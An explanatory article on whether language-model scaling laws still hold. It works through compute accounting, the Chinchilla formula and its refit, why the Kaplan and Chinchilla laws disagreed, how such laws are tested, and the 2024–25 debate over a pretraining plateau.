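# Whether scaling laws still hold for general AI capability, and what small systems can show about it

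## How language models are trained, scaled and measured

A language model is a program that predicts text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it, when the training method stays fixed. Many people in the field draw a broader conclusion from these formulas, that more computing power and data will keep making AI more capable in general.

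People disagree about whether general AI capability depends on scale. Some hold that it keeps rising with compute and data, while others point to a small system that does well, sometimes one that a single person trained at home, and conclude that scale is unnecessary.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is close to the first camp. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Sloan (2026), in *The secret of lightness*, replies in effect that nobody yet understands how to train language models, and that a capable "programmatic reasoner" of about 30 billion parameters ought to be possible. Known scaling laws describe transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and another design might respond differently to compute and data. Sloan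 supports this with argument alone, while a small-system demonstration also provides a working system as evidence.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and training is the search for good values for them. Tokens are the pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word several. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The compute of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which chip makers use for a speed, operations per second.

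A rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens therefore quadruples the compute. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

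The rule is approximate. It omits some of the arithmetic a transformer uses to compare tokens with one another, and the omission becomes noticeable in very long texts. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should count only the parameters active for a given token.

### Prediction and loss

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure for pretraining, the first stage of training. The model's parameters start at random values. The model receives a stretch of real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula turns the probability of the true next token into a penalty. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust the parameters to make the true text slightly more likely. The process repeats an enormous number of times with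 more text.

If each word and the full stop are separate tokens, the sentence "The train left at noon." has six tokens. The model receives "The" and has to predict the other five. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability p | Penalty, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | train | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The train | left | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The train left | at | 0.25 | 1.39 |
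| The train left at | noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The train left at noon | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalties add up to 11.29, and their average, 2.26, is the loss. Raschka (2026) describes the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where the loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. If further training raised the probability of "noon" from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss on this sentence would fall to 2.12. It would not fall to zero however good the model became, because the words "The train left at" do not show whether the train left at noon or at ten.

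Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on another scale. In the example it is about 9.6, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine or ten equally likely tokens. Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which give the total penalty in bits. The total for the five tokens is 16.3 bits, the theoretical minimum that a compression program using this model's predictions would need to store them. A model that predicts text better therefore also allows it to be stored in fewer bits.

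Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is text not used in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. The result depends on the text chosen and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If another tokenizer cut the same sentence into ten predicted tokens instead of five and the total penalty stayed at 11.29, the average per token would halve to 1.13, although the model had predicted the sentence no better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this difficulty about the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that those figures come from held-out text in the company's own codebase. Comparisons within one series of models on one fixed text are much safer than comparisons between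 laboratories.

### Where the compute goes

A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training improves it, partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. The part of post-training that drew the most attention in 2025 and 2026 is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. A checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) designed this stage of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for steady gains over many thousands of steps, following a log-linear pattern in which each doubling of the steps adds about the same number of points. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining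 loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ a great deal in what they can do.

Models also use compute when they answer. Producing a token takes only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before its answer uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 100. This extra computation is called thinking time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that chooses between responding quickly and thinking for longer. Repeated sampling is a cruder way to use more compute, in which the model produces many independent solutions to one problem. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* cite work by Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems with at least one correct solution rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A person or program must still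 identify the correct solution.

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects the result. It gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, for example by letting it run the code it has written and correct the errors. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. A better harness can therefore raise a system's score without any change to the model.

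Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a model gain ability with relatively little compute, but it makes the total compute behind a small model harder to count, because the small model also benefits from the compute somebody else used to train the stronger one. Microsoft AI avoided distillation on principle for MAI-Thinking-1. It acknowledged that distillation is faster but argued that imitated intelligence is harder to steer.

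### How large training runs are

A model's training compute conventionally means the compute used in its final training run, which excludes experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, follows this convention in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. It believes GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included.

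A high-end gaming card can sustain about 6 × 10¹³ useful operations per second in training, well below its specified peak. Over a week, or about 600,000 seconds, that comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train a model of 500 million parameters on 12 billion tokens.

University experiments are typically about a hundred times larger. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a month's work for eight data-centre chips. That much compute was frontier scale in 2019. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, which puts GPT-2 at about 10²¹ FLOP.

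Companies seldom publish how much compute they use to train their frontier systems, the most capable models at a given date, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

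The most recent figures are from early December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to a forum post about the news, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes reinforcement learning. Many people had expected higher figures. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP.

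In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the very largest Claude models may be exceptions that still lie above the line, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, Fable 5.0. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP for a current frontier run and several times that for the largest.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card for a week | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 week |
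| University experiment | 2 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²¹ | 1 to 4 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 11,000 years |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | about 53,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 260,000 years |

### Benchmarks and saturation

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most users care about how well it performs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually by the percentage a system gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences come mostly from chance or from faults in the questions. This can happen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Tests of how long a task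 a model can complete also reach their limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

A small system can match a frontier system on a saturated benchmark, where both score near the maximum, while remaining far behind it on harder work. One benchmark also covers only a narrow range of tasks. Claims about general capability therefore usually rest on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale.

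### Who relies on the scaling claim

Forecasters use the claim that scaling laws hold for general capability to turn predictions about chips and electricity into predictions about AI. Epoch AI calculated that the data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts that companies were already discussing for 2030 would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the claim were false, forecasters could still use that calculation to estimate the size of the runs, but not how capable the models would be. Laboratories rely on scaling to decide which large runs to fund, and Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A laboratory that lost confidence in such forecasts would have reason to shift compute from large final runs to experiments with new methods. Investors pay for the buildings and chips, and the largest AI data centre that Epoch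 AI knows of, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, represents about $35 billion in capital costs. If investors came to believe that small systems could do the same work, they would conclude that such a site gives little advantage in training, though it could still earn money by serving users.

Regulators can use compute to decide which developers a law covers. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute did not affect capability, legislators would need another criterion, such as test performance. But a fixed threshold can fail even if more compute still improves capability. In the same article, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has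 asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but a developer who has them may still gain by using more compute.

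## What a scaling law says and what would count against it

In the strict sense, a scaling law concerns only loss, and it holds only for a fixed recipe. The recipe is everything about training except scale, including the architecture, the mixture of text and the settings of the training algorithm. The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to the final losses:

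L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens as before, and the other five symbols are fitted constants.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that scale can remove. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as the model and its training grow. With α at 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^α by about 21%.

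In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants did not match the published data. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 charts and refitted the equation.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
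| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

There were two causes. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, as the team later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit matches the data much better, but the standard error of B is still more than half of B. Quite different sets of constants can give nearly the same curve over the range of the experiments.

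### A worked example

The table applies the 2022 constants to two models, one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and the other with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 6ND | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Model-size term, A/N^α | 0.354 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.536 | 0.163 |
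| Reducible loss | 0.890 | 0.247 |
| Loss, with E = 1.69 | 2.58 | 1.94 |

The larger run uses 4,900 times as much compute, and its reducible loss is lower by a factor of 3.6. The refit gives losses of 2.53 and 1.97, within 0.05 of the 2022 figures, but its floor is higher, so the reducible loss falls by a factor of 4.5. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so it has to be estimated by extending the curve far past the data. Claims about the share of reducible loss that remains are therefore less certain than claims about the loss itself.

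The formula also implies that, under this recipe, no amount of text would let the 1-billion-parameter model match the larger one. With unlimited new text, its data term would vanish, but its loss would still be 1.69 + 0.35 = 2.04, above the larger model's 1.94. The refit gives 2.17 and 1.97 for the same two losses. A different recipe has different constants and could change this result.

### How to divide the compute

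A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/6N, and the reducible loss becomes

A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving it for N and then for D gives

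N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the two terms shows that N^α and D^β both grow as C to the power αβ/(α+β). Both parts of the reducible loss therefore fall at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculate this exponent as 0.155 for the 2022 constants and 0.178 for the refit. Multiplying compute by ten therefore cuts the reducible loss to about 70% of its previous value with the 2022 constants, or 66% with the refit. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, reducible loss against compute is a straight line whose slope is minus the exponent (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

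The condition for the minimum also shows the fault in the 2022 constants. With the refitted constants, both sides equal 0.028 for the 70-billion-parameter model above, so its split of 20 tokens per parameter is close to optimal. With the 2022 constants, the sides are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that those constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team used for the model it trained. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula for another collection of web text, with α and β equal. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, that fit gives 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, also about 20 tokens per parameter.

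The best ratio hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the ratio and identifies this near-equality as the main empirical finding behind the rule. But the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that developers deliberately train many models on far more text than the rule recommends, since a small model is cheaper to run. The increase in loss can be small. The refit predicts a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens, and 2.25 for one with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, which takes the same training compute. The smaller model needs a quarter as much compute for each token it produces.

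### Why the first two laws disagreed

The 2022 law replaced an earlier one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that, for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050 and no floor. It also concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute. A developer who followed this advice with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

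Laboratories followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by using as much compute as Gopher had used to train a model a quarter of its size on more than four times as much text. That model was Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

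Both teams had measured smooth curves, so it was unclear why they disagreed. The DeepMind team blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training algorithm's steps shrink as a run proceeds. Two later studies found other causes.

Pearce and Song point to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, a table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. The count without embeddings therefore grows faster than the full count as models get larger. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the 2020 experiment, with the same range of sizes and way of counting. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and obtained 0.49 when they counted every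 parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result using more than 900 training runs and corrected the method one step at a time. The exponent in the table describes how the best model size grows with compute.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
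| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Warmup is the start of a training run, when the step size rises from near zero. The 2020 team gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the smallest models was at least as long as their entire ideal training run. Those models needed extra text to get through warmup, so small models trained on a lot of text seemed best for small budgets. This made the best model size appear to grow faster with budget than it really does. The learning-rate schedule that the DeepMind team had suspected made little difference.

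Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning lowered the loss a great deal at small scale but only marginally at large scale. In any experiment, tuning the large models well and the small ones badly therefore makes scale appear to help more than it does.

### When new text runs out

The formula treats every training token as new, but a developer who runs short of text can train on the same text for several complete passes, called epochs. Muennighoff and Rush (2025) report results from 400 training runs on repeated text. For a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as the same quantity of new text. With more repetition, the value of further compute eventually fell to zero.

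Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces D with an effective number of tokens. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, write it out in a form equivalent to this:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R\* is 15, four epochs (three repeats) give a D′ of 3.7U, so the repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. Forty epochs give only 14.9U, and no amount of repetition gives more than 16U. The full law discounts parameters in a similar way when a model is too large for its unique text. With a single epoch, R is zero and the law reduces to the original formula.

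Researchers have not settled on this form. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns incidental details of its training text. With this penalty, too much repetition can make the loss worse, whereas in the older formula it only stops helping. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of too small a model, too little training and overfitting. All of these versions predict that returns to compute will shrink if the supply of new text stops growing, so a slowdown for that reason would not count against the law.

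### Why the curve is a power law

No theory yet derives the measured constants. Hoffmann and colleagues took the three-part shape of their formula from statistics, which usually separates the error of an ideal predictor, the error due to a limited model, and the error due to limited training. Results for much simpler networks and training methods suggest exponents of about 0.5. The measured exponents are lower, so the simple theory makes sense of the formula's shape but overstates how fast error falls with scale.

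Some explanations derive the power law from the data. Text contains a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. If learning the k-th most important pattern reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.3), and a model has room for only the first K patterns, then the remaining loss is the sum of the reductions from all the patterns it has not learned. That sum is roughly proportional to K^(−0.3), which is itself a power law. IAIFI, a US institute for physics and AI, describes a solvable mathematical model of this kind, in which the loss follows a power law because of the statistics of the data. In that model, it is best to increase parameters and data in proportion, as with Chinchilla.

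Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives another explanation, based on superposition, the finding that a language model represents many more features than its layers have dimensions. The features overlap and interfere with one another, and the resulting loss falls in inverse proportion to the width of the layers. Adding layers helps mainly because their errors average out.

The two accounts could both be right, but they have different consequences. If the exponent comes from the statistics of text, a new architecture would probably change it little. If it comes from the way transformers store features, another design might improve faster with scale, a possibility Sloan raises. For now, the law is what *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a local empirical model, and no theorem guarantees that it holds beyond the measured range.

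### Three claims about scaling

People often say that "scaling" is working or has stopped working without saying what they mean. The philosopher Toby Ord separates three claims:

- The scaling law holds, so loss keeps falling along the curve as compute and data grow.
- Laboratories keep increasing the compute they spend on pretraining.
- Each tenfold increase in that compute is worth having in practice.

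Ord, writing almost three years after the release of GPT-4, thought that the scaling law might well still hold, without even a kink. But Ord also thought that the annual growth of pretraining compute at the frontier had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase had become less valuable, possibly because laboratories had already used the best text. Ord's example was GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and which OpenAI soon withdrew. Ord wrote this before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026.

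People often confuse whether a scaling law holds with whether building larger models is worthwhile. GPT-4.5 could have matched the law's prediction exactly and still have disappointed its makers, because the formula doesn't include prices or users. A laboratory that stops enlarging its models may have run out of money, chips or customers willing to pay for a slower model. Neither the disappointment nor the halt would be evidence of a bend in the curve. Even a perfect scaling law would not show that the next tenfold increase is a good investment.

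### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord makes a case for doubting the practical returns to scaling. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), using Kaplan's exponent, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. In the 2020 chart, loss does fall from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Equivalently, if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew so fast. This growth is hard to see in the straight lines of the published charts because both axes are logarithmic and the compute axis covers many more orders of magnitude than the loss axis. The paradox is that scaling has produced impressive systems despite being so inefficient.

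The arithmetic is right, but halving the total loss is an odd target. On the 2022 fit, a model with a loss of 3 could never reach 1.5, because the floor is 1.69. Halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is a more meaningful target. That takes 2^(1/0.155) times the compute, or about 90 times, and about 50 times on the refit. Most of the difference between a million and 90 comes from the floor, because similar data give a much smaller exponent when the curve is fitted without one. When Pearce and Song fitted such a curve to simulated Chinchilla data, again with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they obtained an exponent of about 0.07, near the 0.057 that Kaplan's team had found in its unadjusted data.

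Further improvements still require large increases in training compute. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, a 90-fold increase takes almost three years. Each tenfold increase also lowers the loss by less than the one before. On the 2022 fit, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.27 starting from the 1-billion-parameter run, but only by about 0.07 starting from Chinchilla.

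Whether 0.07 is a small gain depends on how much it improves the model's abilities. Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute, and their predicted losses differ by only 0.06 using the 2022 constants and 0.03 using the refit. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Average loss can change little despite a gain like this because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict without much understanding, such as those that complete a common phrase. If an improvement of 0.05 came entirely from one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would fall by 2.5, and the model would assign the correct token about twelve times as much probability as before.

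Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this in 2020. They warned that smooth progress in loss might conceal what look like qualitative changes in ability, and suggested that even a small decrease near the floor could be a significant improvement. The forum post *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* mentions evidence that other kinds of generative model, as their loss approached its floor, kept getting better at a different task, classification, after further training. This counts against the claim that the last bit of reducible loss is worthless, but it does not establish how much ability improves with a given reduction in loss, which only tests of ability can measure.

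Ord accepts part of this reply. *The Scaling Paradox* calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but accepts that a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its technical scores. In 2020 there was also room to spend thousands of times more on a training run than anyone had yet spent, so companies could still pay a steep price.

### What would refute the law

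A scaling law would be refuted if, under a fixed recipe, the losses of larger runs began to lie above the curve fitted to smaller runs, by more than the variation between repeated runs, and the gap grew with scale. Total loss levelling off near E would not refute the law, because the formula already includes that floor. A large run that went wrong because of poor settings would not refute it either. A new small model that beats an old large one is evidence of a better recipe, but it doesn't show how either recipe responds to scale.

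"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) pointed out a contradiction in its own law. Its equation for compute predicted that loss would eventually fall below what its equation for data allowed, because training text grew so slowly with compute. The two curves crossed at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The paper expected its predictions to fail at or before that point and conjectured that transformers would reach their maximum performance there. Current frontier runs use about a hundred times as much compute, and models have continued to improve. The original formula failed, but loss still falls predictably with scale under a revised formula that includes a minimum loss and a different balance between parameters and text.

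Critics could fairly object that a law is hard to refute if researchers revise it after every surprise. The floor makes such revision too easy, since a slightly higher E can account for a slight bend. The formula from Caballero and colleagues is even more flexible because it allows any number of bends. A good fit to existing data therefore proves little, so Caballero's team judges its formula by how well it predicts runs left out of the fit.

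By that standard, the Chinchilla formula has a mixed record. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widened. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a formula in which the effects of parameters and data interact. The two were about equally accurate at the farthest extrapolation when fitted to a full grid of training runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the other's when they were fitted to a sparse, L-shaped set.

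A test of a scaling law has to rule out the explanations that have confused earlier results. Every run needs the same recipe, including one rule for how settings such as the learning rate change with model size. The test needs runs at several scales, because any number of curves can fit the loss of a single model. Those scales have to cover a wide range, because ten times the compute changes reducible loss by only about 30%, and over a short range a curve with a floor looks much like one without. The experimenter also has to publish the prediction, with a margin of error, before training the largest model, so that they can't choose a formula to fit the result.

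The Marin project, an open research community, ran a test of this kind with its Delphi models. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the group registered a forecast in advance for a run of 10²³ FLOP, based on models trained with at most 1/300 of that compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. The approach also works on data other than text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models trained on particle-physics data, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times the compute. All five came within 1% of the prediction.

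Forecast errors look smaller as percentages of total loss than as percentages of reducible loss, because most of the total is irreducible. For a model at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, an error of 1% is about 0.02, or 8% of the reducible loss. An error of 0.2% is under 2% of the reducible loss, which is still a good prediction so far beyond the data.

The Delphi runs also show that loss can be predictable even when the standard formula predicts it badly. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on the seven largest runs. The Marin group's forecast missed the loss by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit missed it by 0.149. The second error is several times the predicted difference in loss between the Gopher and Chinchilla models. A statistical model that learned to correct the Chinchilla fit missed by only 0.009. Its error rose from about 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³, so even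 the best method became less accurate as it extrapolated to larger runs. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the compute of a current frontier run.

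## Whether pretraining is still improving at the frontier

The Delphi runs were too small to show whether pretraining still works at the frontier. Companies kept their loss figures secret until November 2026. For two years before that, many observers believed pretraining had stopped producing better models.

### The plateau debate of 2024 and 2025

The belief that gains from pretraining were slowing spread through press reports in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's hopes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was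 no wall. The reports relied largely on unnamed employees' impressions of how well the models performed tasks. Without loss figures, nobody outside the companies could tell whether a scaling law had failed or the models had improved as predicted and still disappointed people.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model, built with more pretraining compute and data and with changes to the architecture and training algorithm. GPT-4.5 did not reason before answering. The announcement compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

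| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

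GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six benchmarks and answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But o3-mini was much better at mathematics and repairing software, and far cheaper to run. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o, and the company was already unsure whether to keep offering it to developers.

People drew opposite conclusions from the release of GPT-4.5. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns and that the focus had moved to reasoning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model proof that the scaling paradigm could continue. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI can project the gain from ten times as much compute, and that the model matched the projection for a "GPT-4.5".

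Both could be right, since a model can reach its predicted loss and still not be worth its price. GPT-4.5 was also a poor test of what scale alone can do. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a significantly smaller model, outperformed it in many areas, and suggests that GPT-4.5's training data was partly to blame. GPT-4.5's knowledge ended in October 2023, and methods for producing synthetic training text had improved since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had newer data and more reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show how a large model trained with the newer methods would have done.

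### Why companies stopped enlarging their models

OpenAI did not release a larger model for some time after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes that even GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. One possible reason is that a company with a limited number of chips could expect a larger gain from reasoning training, at least until it had used up the easy improvements. On the mathematics benchmark above, a small model with reasoning training scored 87%, while GPT-4.5 scored only 37% with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

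Chips were scarce as well. Altman said that OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-4.5 because it had run out of GPUs, the chips that train and run these models, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Model Sees Patterns and Thinks Creatively*. At first only developers and subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. The shortage affects large models more than small ones. If a developer trains with ten times the compute and divides it between model size and data as Chinchilla recommends, the resulting model needs about 3.2 times as much compute to produce each token. The developer trains the model once but needs this extra compute for every answer.

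Reasoning adds to the problem because the model writes many more tokens, both in its answers and in every attempt during reinforcement learning, and each token takes more computation with a larger base model. Memory also limited model size. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit in 2023 and 2024, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, while a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. Developers could spread a model over several servers, but the slower links between them reduced efficiency. Newer systems connect 72 chips with fast links, so they can hold much larger models.

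These are all reasons to delay a larger model even when loss is falling as predicted, and most weaken as hardware improves. The belief that pretraining had plateaued needed a direct test against loss figures from frontier models.

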